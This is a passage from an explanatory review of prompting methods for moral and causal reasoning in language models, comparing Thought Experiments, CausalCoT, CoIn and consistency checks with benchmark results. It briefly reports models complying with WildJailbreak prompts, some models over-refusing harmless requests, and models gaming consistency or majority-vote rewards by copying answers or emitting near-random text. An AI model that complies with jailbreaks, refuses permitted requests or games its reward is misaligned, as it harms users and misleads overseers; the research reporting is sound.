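| Scruples: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 39.4 | 17,890 |

Thought Experiments performed worst of these four prompts in every row. On ETHICS, it used at least 20 times as many tokens as few-shot chain of thought, which needed 513 to 629 per item, and still did worse.

On ETHICS, Gemini with Thought Experiments seems to have erred mainly by condemning harmless behaviour. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly condemned about 44 unacceptable actions and correctly cleared about 27 acceptable ones, compared with 47 and 43 for GPT-4.1 on a sample of about the same size. In the haircut item, the invented circumstances excused the narrator, but a model can just as easily imagine bad motives or hidden harm and reach the opposite verdict.

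The third classification task, ETHICS-Contrast, pairs items with slightly edited versions, and the edit may or may not change the right answer. In one pair, someone lights a cigarette while getting into a taxi in the original and while getting out of it in the edited version. GPT-4.1 got 98% of the original items right with either the direct question or Thought Experiments. On the edited versions, it got 94.5% right with the direct question and 86% with Thought Experiments.

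There are good reasons not to treat these scores as a verdict on the whole idea:

- Thought Experiments ran on 100 items per classification test, or 50 for Claude, because of its cost, while the direct question ran on up to 1,700. On ETHICS-Contrast, Claude's result comes from just 25 pairs. Still, when Thomas and colleagues compared prompts on the items they had in common, few-shot chain of thought and plan-and-solve were both significantly better on all three tasks.
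- The solved examples came from the same datasets as the test items, which favours the few-shot prompts. This can't explain why the direct question and plan-and-solve also won, since neither has examples. But Ma and colleagues got their best result with examples, and Thomas and colleagues didn't test that version.
- Each method had one fixed set of prompts. The only wording they print for Thought Experiments asks whether it would be safe to fulfil a request, which fits a chatbot deciding whether to refuse better than it fits a moral judgment.
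- A program extracted the answers from free text, and long responses give it more chances to misread one.

Thought Experiments had one clear success, on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. GPT-4.1 complied with 48.7% of the harmful requests when it answered directly and 15.6% with Thought Experiments. Gemini fell from 74.1% to 15.9% and DeepSeek from 69.1% to 22.2%, while Claude stayed at 10%. But Gemini and DeepSeek also refused more harmless requests, 8.9% instead of 1%. Each model faced at most 45 harmful requests in this condition, so the percentages are rough. The method may have done well here, despite doing badly on everyday morality, because looking for hidden harm is useful when someone may be hiding it.

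The same test gives some evidence that the choosing step adds little. When GPT-4.1 wrote one summary instead of three, it complied with the same share of harmful requests at half the cost.

### When the questions are worth their cost

Many current models can reason before they answer without any special prompt, but this seldom changes their moral verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios with this "thinking mode" on and off. Depending on the model, 1% to 9% of verdicts changed. Madur had no answer key, so the changes may not have been improvements, and some of the thinking was very brief (33 tokens on average for Claude). With thinking on, the models agreed somewhat more on the 21 scenarios that had divided them, although that result is statistically fragile. Extra deliberation,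 if it helps at all, probably helps on contested cases like these.

A model can also ask what-if questions about its own working. Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, had small models ask "What if this step is wrong?" about their solutions to maths problems, and then trained them on the results. Parab claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over chain of thought in the abstract, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 2.7 points, for a model with 1 billion parameters. For the two largest models, the gain was 0.18 points. Parab describes the baseline inconsistently, once as plain prompting and once as the same training without the self-criticism, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the questions.

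The full procedure is hard to justify for routine judgments with a capable model. A direct question is the sensible starting point, and adding a few solved examples takes less work than the full procedure. The procedure is more promising for a weaker model choosing between two alternatives, or for screening suspicious requests where some unnecessary refusals are acceptable.

Self-posed questions are also useful when a description leaves out facts that would change the answer and somebody can supply them. The model may then only need to pose the questions, not answer them. For example, it can ask whether the children agreed to the haircut, and a person who knows can answer. If nobody knows, the model can give a separate verdict for each plausible answer, which shows what each verdict assumes. None of these studies tested this shorter version, so it still needs to be compared with asking the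 model directly, on cases with known answers.

When the question is causal, the model can also invent a circumstance that it should have inferred from the evidence. Suppose a model working on the caterer's bill generates the question "What is the service fee?" and answers with a plausible guess of a dollar a tray. It will calculate $654.28 for eleven trays, but the old bill shows that the fee was 50 cents a tray, so the correct total is $648.78.

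## Prompts that prescribe the steps of a causal argument

Thought Experiments lets the model choose its own questions, so it can guess a fee that it could have found from the old bill. Other prompts fix the steps in advance, telling the model to write down what causes what and identify the kind of question before it calculates anything.

The best-known of these scripts is CausalCoT (causal chain of thought), which Jin, Chen and colleagues introduced in *CLADDER* (2023) along with a set of test questions whose name is usually written CLadder.

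### CausalCoT on a treatment example

Suppose half of all patients with some illness are severe cases. Doctors give a treatment mostly to the sickest, so 80% of treated patients are severe cases but only 20% of untreated ones. The recovery rates are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 40% | 30% |
| All patients | 50% | 70% |

Treated patients do better in both groups but worse overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To find out whether the treatment helps, CausalCoT takes the model through six steps:

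1. Draw the causal graph. The model lists each direct cause with an arrow: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, treatment → recovery.
2. Name the type of question. The prompt offers ten types, and this one is an "average treatment effect".
3. Write the question in symbols: P(recovery | do(treatment)) − P(recovery | do(no treatment)).
4. Collect the data. The model needs the share of severe cases, 0.5, and the four recovery rates for mild and severe cases.
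5. Find a formula that uses only those data. Severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, so the model has to compare like with like. It takes the recovery rate at each level of severity and averages the two using the mix of severity among all patients.
6. Calculate. With treatment, recovery is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. Without it, recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.

A final prompt asks for a one-word answer, which here is "yes". The treatment was 20 points behind in the raw comparison but 10 points ahead after adjustment.

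The answer depends on the graph from step 1. If staff had recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the treatment was making mild cases severe, the first arrow would run from treatment to severity. Then, if nothing else influenced who got the treatment, the raw comparison would be correct, and the treatment would lower recovery by 20 points. The recovery rates are the same under both graphs, so the model can't determine the arrow's direction from them.

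This question is interventional because it concerns the treatment's effect across all patients. A counterfactual question would concern one person, such as whether a severely ill patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Out of 100 severe cases, 40 recover if treated and 30 if untreated. Those 30 might all be among the 40, or none of them might be, so the probability that this patient would have recovered without treatment could be anything from 0 to 75%.

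CausalCoT's prompt nevertheless includes the sentence "There is an identifiable answer." This is true on CLadder, because the program that writes the questions always supplies enough information. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder therefore never tests whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. When using the prompt on real questions, it is better to delete that sentence and ask the model to say when the data are insufficient to answer the question.

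### What the script did for GPT-4

CLadder contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions about small causal graphs, most with three or four variables. A program computes each answer with formal rules and then turns the problem into a short story. Some stories follow common sense, some contradict it (for example, the ability to swim affects study habits), and some use invented words such as "zory" and "qixy". A model that only repeats familiar causal claims should do worse on the last two kinds.

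These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

| Level | Direct question | CausalCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 63.01 | 83.35 |
| Intervention | 62.82 | 67.47 |
| Counterfactual | 60.55 | 62.05 |
| All questions | 62.03 | 70.40 |

Most of the gain came from the associational questions, which require statistics but no theory of causation. The gain on the counterfactual questions was only 1.5 points.

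The scores for the separate steps help explain this. GPT-4 drew the graphs almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97 for the arrows, and got 99% of the arithmetic right. But its F1 for naming the type of question was only 51 overall and 42 on counterfactual questions, and it found the right formula 53% of the time. The script tells the model to "deduce" a formula without explaining how, and it has no separate step for abduction.

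A yes-or-no answer can be correct even when these steps contain mistakes, as an example from Jin and colleagues shows. The question is whether a vaccine increases deaths. Vaccination lowers the death rate from 7% to 4% among vulnerable people and from 5.8% to 1% among the rest, an average drop of 3.9 points. Their diagram of CausalCoT matches these rates to the wrong groups and gives a drop of 2.1 points, but the answer is still "no". The question also gives an overall death rate of 5% for vaccinated people, which is impossible if neither group's rate is above 4%. The adjustment formula doesn't use that number, so this mistake doesn't affect the result.

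*NoisyCausal* (2026) reports a similar gain on a different set of questions, with 62.8% for GPT-4 and 73.4% for CausalCoT. Prompts of this type did noticeably worse when the questions contained altered values or irrelevant variables, as real questions often do.

Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), later authors have used CLadder results to make much stronger claims. The original comparison did not include ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so it can't show whether GPT-4 benefited from the causal steps or just from reasoning before it answered.

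### CoIn and the CounterBench questions

Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, published at a 2026 conference, wrote a script specifically for counterfactual questions. They called it CoIn, for counterfactual inference, and tested it on 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invented events. Each question involves five to nine events, and half of the answers are "yes". There are five types:

- Basic questions change one event.
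- Joint questions change several at once.
- Nested questions make one supposition and then another within it.
- Conditional questions add an observation.
- Backdoor questions involve an event that affects both the changed event and the outcome.

The following question shows how CausalCoT can go wrong. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog occurs when Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd and then Wrox. If neither Nuv nor Splee had occurred, would Wrox still have occurred?

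Under CausalCoT, the model wrote the link between Druk and Plog as "Druk → Plog". This is correct as a graph, but it loses the word "not", because an arrow shows that one thing affects another without showing how. The model then reasoned that without Druk there would be no Plog, and so no Wrox.

CoIn has five phases:

1. Extraction. The model draws the graph and also lists the known values and the rule for each event, such as "Plog occurs if Druk does not".
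2. Abduction. It infers whatever the observed facts reveal about events that the question doesn't mention. Here there is nothing to infer.
3. Intervention. It replaces the rules for the changed events with fixed values, so Nuv and Splee are both off.
4. Forward inference. It picks an event whose causes it already knows, works out its value and adds that to the list. If it can't yet work out one event, it tries another, and it continues until it reaches the target. Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. The answer is "yes".
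5. Validation. It recalculates every event from the rules and compares the results with its list.

The last phase can catch a mistake in phase 4. It is less likely to catch a misread rule or a bad inference in phase 2, because it recalculates with the same rules and inferred values.

The original scores, in percent, were as follows for six of the ten models:

| Model | Direct question | CausalCoT | CoIn |
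|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |

Guessing would score 50%, so most models did no better than chance on the direct question. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. Chen and colleagues write that CausalCoT brought most models little or no improvement, but six of the ten gained more than 7 points. The weakest, a small older model called Babbage-002, couldn't follow the prescribed steps and scored 9.8% with CausalCoT because most of its output contained no recognisable answer.

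CoIn's large lead extends to questions its authors didn't write. On CLadder's counterfactual questions, tested with two small Gemini models, it scored 78.98%, against 64.77% for CausalCoT and 64.20% for the direct question. But CoIn's prompt, unlike CausalCoT's, includes worked examples, so the five phases may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

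CoIn did worst on the backdoor questions, the type that most resembles a real case with an unknown cause. With CoIn, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.4% of the basic questions right but only 74.5% of the backdoor questions. A basic question can be as simple as removing the first event in a chain, whereas in a backdoor question the model may first have to infer whether the common cause occurred.

### The same script on a later model

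Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) made the missing comparison in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*. They took 1,000 common-sense questions from CLadder and wrote two more versions of each, one with implausible causal links and one with nonsense words. Their direct prompt asked for "yes" or "no" at the end, so the model could reason first.

They also tried two methods of their own, CausalToT and CausalPoT. CausalToT turns CausalCoT's six steps into a tree of thought, a method in which the model writes several candidates for a step and continues from the best. The model wrote three candidates for each of the hard steps and scored them from 1 to 10. CausalPoT adapts a technique called program of thoughts. The model writes a short Python program using DoWhy, a library for causal calculations. A computer runs the program, and the model answers from the result.

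The first column of results covers all three versions of the questions. The other three cover the common-sense version only.

| Model and prompt | All | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 82.0 | 95.1 | 90.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 83.2 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o, CausalCoT | 79.6 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o, CausalToT | 86.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 | 76.4 |
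| GPT-4o, CausalPoT | 90.8 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| o3-mini, direct | 86.8 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, direct | 88.1 | 97.3 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

CausalCoT, which had raised GPT-4's score by 8 points, lowered GPT-4o's by 2.4, and GPT-4o did worse on all three versions of the questions. Self-consistency over ten CausalCoT answers only brought the score back to 82.0%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did slightly better than CausalCoT with or without self-consistency, and took almost no extra compute.

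Shrestha and colleagues also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to the direct prompt. The model misunderstood the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, and answered by intuition without calculating in 23. It misread the data in only 8. These are largely the weaknesses that CausalCoT exposed in GPT-4, and listing the steps in the prompt evidently doesn't fix them.

CausalPoT helped most with counterfactual questions, where GPT-4o gained 22 points. The program has to carry out the calculation, and the library supplies some of the causal tools. The prompt also contains three example programs, one for each of Pearl's levels, and a warning against the common mistake of confusing "the probability of A given B" with "the probability of A and B". Nobody has tested how much each of these contributes.

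Scores on CounterBench have risen too. Wang and colleagues tested six 2026 models on it, and scores ranged from 76.74% (Qwen3-Max) to 85.71% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), with GPT-5.5 at 83.57%. The finding that models answer such questions at chance level is therefore out of date. But the much older DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.8% with CoIn, so the script might improve the newer models' scores as well. Wang and colleagues tried CoIn only on their own open-ended questions.

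### Which stage fails

A prompt that prescribes steps helps if it supports the model at the stage where the model would otherwise go wrong. Yang and colleagues divided counterfactual reasoning into four stages and tested GPT-5 and six other models on each stage separately, giving them the correct results of the earlier stages. The tests used 11 datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code.

One of their examples is a student who might have had a tutor. Tutoring can raise an exam score both directly and by increasing the hours spent studying. Study time is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect from cause to outcome.

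The models built the graph well, with F1 scores mostly above 90. These scores are weak evidence that a model can discover causes, because the prompt had already named the variables and their roles, and the arrows follow almost mechanically from the roles. The models were also good at identifying which condition the question changed. They had more trouble identifying mediators that the text didn't mention and working out the new outcome. GPT-5's F1 on the outcome ranged from 69.4 to 88.0 depending on the dataset, while that of Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, ranged from 39.2 to 63.5.

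These results agree with the other studies. Much of CausalCoT consists of identifying variables and the causal arrows between them, which models do well when the question spells them out. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the errors under CausalCoT came from the inference itself, after the model had identified the relationships correctly.

Yang and colleagues then tried three general-purpose prompts on the harder stages, using four of the models. An ordinary chain of thought raised the F1 for the outcome by 2 to 5 points, self-consistency by 2.4 to 6 points, and a tree of thought by 2.7 to 5 points. But on a dataset of logical arguments, a tree of thought raised this F1 less than an ordinary chain of thought did for all four models.

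They blame overthinking, and give the example of a runner who collapses during a marathon. The simpler prompts gave the expected mediator, dehydration, while the tree of thought gave "lack of training" or "overexertion". Lack of training is a poor answer, since it came before the race. But overexertion seems at least as good as dehydration, and neither appears in the text, so some of the apparent overthinking may be disagreement with a debatable answer key. Their tree of thought also chose between candidates by how closely the wording resembled the task, which is a weak guide to whether a causal step is right.

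### Writing the question as code

CausalPoT runs a program, but code can also be used just to lay out the question, since "if this, then that" relationships are far more explicit in code than in stories. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,871 short stories. In one, Janice spends all day perfecting the frosting on her birthday cupcakes, and her colleagues love them. The model has to rewrite the ending as if she had rushed the frosting, changing as little as possible.

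The code version puts the original event and its ending under an "if" and the changed event under an "elif" (Python's "else if"). Each event is a function with its sentence from the story as a comment, and the model fills in the last function. The text version states the same causal links in ordinary English.

Liu and colleagues scored the endings by how closely their wording matched endings that people had written, using a measure called BLEU:

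| Model | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Mixtral | 37.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 | 18.7 | 33.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 22.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 | 49.0 | 40.4 |

Code helped eight of the nine models in the full comparison, but GPT-3 did worse with it. Qwen1.5 also did worse with code when the prompt included one worked example, scoring 55.0 with code and 63.4 without.

These gains may have little to do with causal reasoning. The human-written endings stay close to the originals, so a model can raise its score by copying more of the original. When people compared Mixtral's endings, they thought the code version preserved the original better in 51% of cases and the text version in 10.5%. They were almost evenly split on which ending made more sense in the changed story, choosing the code version in 23% of cases and the text version in 21.5%, with ties in the rest. The code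 format seems to have made the model edit more carefully. All of these models are now old, and these results don't justify rewriting prompts as code today.

### Scripts on open-ended questions

CLadder and CounterBench supply all the rules, but most people who ask "what if" want the model to supply them. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 two specialised prompts, CausalCoT and CoIn, on their 220 open questions. The final score averages a process score, which credits causal links that the text supports, and a coverage score, which credits mechanisms and constraints.

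| Prompt | Process | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| CausalCoT | 66.12 | 68.37 | 67.25 |
| CoIn | 69.61 | 62.33 | 65.97 |
| Short answer | 67.47 | 63.69 | 65.58 |
| Long answer | 66.69 | 63.73 | 65.21 |

CausalCoT's gain is almost entirely in coverage, perhaps because listing the variables first makes the model less likely to forget one. CoIn improved the links between claims but slightly reduced coverage. Its final score is only 0.39 points above that of the short answer, which is too little to count as evidence for the method.

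CausalCoT's flat process score conceals two large changes that cancel out:

| Process score by subject | Plain | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 72.77 | 63.98 | 69.16 |
| History and society | 57.38 | 68.32 | 69.60 |
| Mixed | 65.32 | 68.78 | 73.65 |

CausalCoT raised the score by 11 points on history and society and lowered it by 9 on science. Changing the answer's length moved either score by less than a point, so these shifts are probably more than noise. Wang and colleagues don't explain them. A plausible reason is that GPT-5.5 already sets out scientific mechanisms in order, so the script mostly interferes, whereas its historical answers tend to jump from event to event and improve when the model is told to connect them. If so, it makes sense to use the script for questions about institutions or wars and leave it out for questions about physics. However,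 one model on one benchmark is weak evidence for this rule, and CausalCoT raised the coverage score in every subject, including science.

### What a script adds to a model that already reasons

Models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whatever the prompt. Without prescribed steps, both beat GPT-4o with CausalCoT by at least 7 points on CLadder, and R1 also beat GPT-4o with CausalToT. Training now provides much of what prescribed steps once did. Only CausalPoT, which runs code, stayed ahead of both models, at 90.8%, and a user can get that advantage by letting the model write and run a program.

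A script may still be worth using because it lets readers check the assumptions. In the treatment example, a doctor can see, without knowing any formula, whether the arrow between severity and treatment points the right way. Correcting the arrow changes the conclusion about the treatment from harmful to helpful. It is better still to say in the initial prompt that staff recorded severity before treatment and that doctors used it to decide whom to treat.

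For a question about a past case, the most useful parts of CoIn to borrow are its abduction and validation phases. CoIn's validation recalculates the changed world, so it can miss a wrong guess about the hidden factor. The prompt should therefore also tell the model to put the inferred value back into the actual case and check whether it reproduces what happened. With the caterer's bill, a guess of a dollar a tray gives $356.88 for the original six trays, but the customer paid $353.88, so the model can reject the guess before calculating the bill for eleven trays.

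## Changing the premise and changing it back as a check

The caterer's old bill is a useful check because it records what really happened. Many questions come with no such record. For these, Lin and colleagues propose having the model change the premise of a question and then change it back, which should return it to its first answer. They call this double counterfactual consistency, and it has four steps:

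1. Answer the original question. Twelve pens at $3 each cost $36.
2. Change one condition and answer again. At $4 each, the pens cost $48.
3. Undo the change and answer a third time. At $3 each, they cost $36.
4. Compare the first and third answers. Here they match, so the model passes.

In their notation, T is the condition that changes (0 for its original state, 1 for its changed state) and Z is the rest of the question. Ŷ(0, Z) is the first answer and Ŷ′(0, Z) is the answer after the change has been undone. The test is:

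DCC(T, Z) = 1{Ŷ(0, Z) = Ŷ′(0, Z)}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The answer to the changed question, Ŷ(1, Z), doesn't appear in the formula.

The model makes up both the change and the instruction that undoes it, and it writes all three answers in one output. The check doesn't need an answer key, and Lin and colleagues use its result to measure a model's consistency, to reject inconsistent outputs and sample again, and to reward consistent outputs in training.

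"Undo" here means treating the change as if it never happened, which is easy to confuse with reversing it later. In one printed output, a shop sells five extra smart TVs because of a promotion, and the model then undoes the extra sales by cancelling the promotion. The sum comes out right, but cancelling a real promotion wouldn't take back the TVs already sold. It is safer to tell the model to answer as if the change had never been made.

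### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a model adds the number of pens to the price when it should multiply. It answers 15, 16 and 15, so it passes the check even though every answer is wrong. A model that ignores both changes answers 36, 36 and 36 and also passes. A model that answers 36, 50 and 36 passes too, although its answer to the changed question is wrong.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent and wrong, and they count this as an advantage of the check because it separates causal reasoning from accuracy. But the adding model has the wrong rule for how price affects cost, and causal reasoning is mainly for getting that rule right. They also argue that the third answer depends on the second being correct, but the model can work out the cost at $3 without using its answer for $4.

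### When resampling until the answers agree helps

Even a check that lets wrong answers through can be useful, provided it stops more of them than it stops right ones. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right, c the probability that a right answer passes, and w the probability that a wrong one passes. An attempt is right and passes with probability pc, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)w. If the model keeps trying until it passes, the probability that the accepted answer is right is therefore:

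pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are right (p = 0.6), and the check passes 80% of right answers (c = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (w = 0.4). It then accepts 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of accepted answers are right. If w is also 0.8, 32 wrong answers pass and accuracy stays at 60%. If wrong answers pass more often than right ones, say with c = 0.6 and w = 0.9, accuracy falls to 50%. A high pass rate alone therefore doesn't show that the check is useful. Running the check on questions with known answers, and counting passes separately for right and wrong first answers, gives estimates of c and w.

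Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this reasoning on a simpler check, in which one model judges whether another's answer is correct. They subtracted the original accuracy from the accuracy of accepted answers and called the difference "verifier gain". Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted well how much accuracy improved when one model had up to ten tries to give an answer the other accepted. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers.

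The formula applies to one question at a time, which matters if the model repeats the same errors on every attempt. Suppose it always gets 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Resampling can't raise its score, however good the check is, but the user can still use the check to decide which answers to distrust. With c = 0.8 and w = 0.4, discarding every answer that fails on the first attempt would leave 64 answers, 48 of them right.

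In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for stubborn errors, meaning wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. On a set of science questions, these were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the large models. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples did about as well as chance at spotting the stubborn errors.

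An answer that passes only after many attempts is also less trustworthy. With the same c and w, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time needs 1.3 attempts on average, and the accepted answer is right 95% of the time. For a question it gets right only 10% of the time, these figures are 2.3 attempts and 18%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematics, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones grew with the number of attempts needed. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of attempts and treat the question as unanswered if none has passed by then.

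### Results on altered problems

Lin and colleagues tried the method on problems that a model can't solve by recalling a memorised answer. The problems come from a system that Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) describe in *RE-IMAGINE*. It starts with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a short Python solution to each. A program alters the solution, and running the altered code gives the new answer. GPT-4o describes the alteration in a sentence added to the problem. GPT-4o then translates the new problem back into code, and the system keeps the problem only if that code gives the same answer as the altered code.

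One type of alteration, InsertConditional, sets a quantity to zero unless some condition holds. In one problem, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old as Sherry, and Randolph is 5 years older than Sydney, so Randolph is 55. The altered problem adds that Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and that otherwise his age counts as 0. Since he is only 5 years older, the answer changes to 0.

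Xu and colleagues found that alterations of this kind, which change the logic of a problem, made problems harder for reasons other than length. Models did worse on altered problems that took three steps than on original problems that took seven. The researchers also checked samples by hand and found that about 5% of the InsertConditional problems were faulty.

Lin and colleagues used these problems and a second type that adds a distracting fact without changing the answer. They also used altered problems from CruxEval, where the model predicts the input or output of a short Python function. The altered version asks the model to suppose that a piece of text in the function is a random string. The model started from each altered problem, made a further change of its own, and then undid that change.

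They tested six small open models, two each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families, and resampled until the first and third answers agreed. This took 3.97 attempts on average. They compared the results with a direct question and with a prompt containing two worked examples:

- On altered arithmetic, accuracy rose substantially over both baselines for most models.
- On altered code, the Llama models improved and the others got worse.
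- On the original GSM8K, there was little or no gain over worked examples alone.
- On the original CruxEval, the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini improved.

The Qwen models were an exception to the gains on arithmetic. Worked examples made them perform much worse on problems with a distracting fact, and the consistency check recovered only part of the loss. Lin and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted the way Qwen normally rechecks its work. When they replaced the examples with plain instructions for the three steps, the Qwen models beat both baselines on both kinds of altered arithmetic problems. For a model that already reasons at length, plain instructions are a better first choice than worked examples.

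Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of gain on the original GSM8K to memorisation, since a model that has memorised the answers gains little from reasoning about causes. A simpler explanation may be that the models had little room to improve, since Xu and colleagues found that most models they tested got about 95% of the original problems right. With p = 0.95, c = 0.8 and w = 0.4, the formula gives 97.4%.

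### How the check fails

Lin and colleagues print several full outputs, and these show how the check can reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. Phi-4 correctly found that there were 14 balls. It then raised the total to 70 and got 22. When it put the total back to 62, it also cut the stuffed animals to 6, supposedly to correct a counting mistake, and got 16. Both new answers were right for the questions the model had written, but the check rejected the correct answer of 14 because the model hadn't restored the original question. Qwen3 8B made a similar mistake in a problem about sunscreen, where it restored how often someone applied the sunscreen but doubled the size of the bottle.

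These mistakes make the consistency score harder to interpret. On GSM8K, most models had higher accuracy than consistency, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorised shortcuts. But a model that solves every problem properly and makes mistakes only when undoing its changes would show the same pattern. Formatting can also lower the score, because it compares strings of text and may count two ways of writing the same number as different answers.

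The opposite failure, in which a wrong answer passes the check, appears in Llama 3.2 3B's output for the Randolph problem. The model first wrote that 55 is at least 63, so it concluded that Randolph would reveal his age and answered 55. It then changed the premise so that Randolph would give a random number if he didn't meet the condition, and answered that his age "cannot be determined". For the third question, it restated this change instead of undoing it, but still answered 55. The output passes because the first and third answers match, but the right answer is 0.

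Lin and colleagues say the model returned to 55 by copying its first answer. They had trained it by rewarding matching answers, and had continued training for longer than usual to see what would go wrong. Since the first answer is still in its context when the model writes the third, repeating it is the easiest way to earn the reward.

With less training, the reward worked slightly better on the altered arithmetic than resampling did. The training used the test questions but not their answers. Lin and colleagues say stopping the training early is essential.

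Other experiments that reward agreement have had the same problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a model 32 attempts at each maths problem and rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training, but with one training set it began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The model eventually wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned it the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

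The damage can be harder to see than that. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how models trained on majority votes kept putting the same wrong answer in the answer box, while the reasoning above it stayed largely orderly. Encouraging more varied answers isn't a full solution either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging all answers equally can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority.

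### Separate calls and extra computation

To prevent copying, Lin and colleagues suggest asking the model the three questions in separate calls, so that it can't see its first answer when it gives the third. A self-review experiment in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) gives good reason to hide that answer. When models reviewed their own earlier answers, their accuracy hardly changed. One model got 414 maths questions right after review and 416 without it.

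Separate calls also make it possible to fix the wording of each question in advance, so that the model can't botch the undoing. For the pens, the calls could be:

1. Twelve pens cost $3 each. What is the total?
2. Twelve pens cost $3 each. Suppose they had cost $4. What would the total have been?
3. Twelve pens cost $4 each. Suppose they had cost $3. What would the total have been?

The third question now starts from the changed price, so a model that ignores suppositions answers 48 and fails. In the original method it would have passed with 36, 36 and 36. Nobody seems to have tested this version. It still wouldn't catch the model that adds, which would answer 15, 16 and 15 as before.

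In a fresh call, the model doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it still has the same misconceptions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model look for errors planted in code and documents, either in the conversation that had produced the code and documents or in a new one. The model scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence, because Song's records for these runs are incomplete and finding planted errors is a different task from answering questions.

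Using a different model for the third call is more promising. When Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. Lu and colleagues likewise found that models gained more when a model from another family judged their answers.

The extra calls cost money, and it isn't clear how much of the original improvement came from changing the premise and changing it back. Each attempt contains three answers, so 3.97 attempts produce about 12 answers per question, while the baselines got one. A vote among 12 direct answers might have done as well, and so might asking the original question twice and repeating this until the two answers matched. Lin and colleagues asked questions twice when they studied consistency as a measure, but not when they compared accuracy on the altered problems.

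The worked examples also differed, since each one in the consistency prompt contains three solved questions instead of one. Xu and colleagues found that most models did much better on altered problems when the examples paired each original with its altered version, although their prompt also included the original version of the test question with its solution. The results therefore show that the whole method can beat asking for a single answer, but not which part of it is responsible.

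### Before and after

A changed question is more useful as a check when its answer constrains the answer to the original. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) applies this idea to the order of events. For example, if a model answers yes when asked whether a couple married after they moved to Maine, and yes again when asked whether they married before they moved, its answers are inconsistent.

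Their method uses three prompts. The model first writes the changed question, for example by replacing "after" with "before", and then answers it. In the third prompt, it answers the original question with the changed question and answer included, so it can reconsider if the two answers conflict. This worked better than reversing the answer to the changed question, because reversing turns every mistake on the changed question into a mistake on the original.

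The model only has to give compatible answers to two questions about the same events. The story stays the same, so this isn't a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense.

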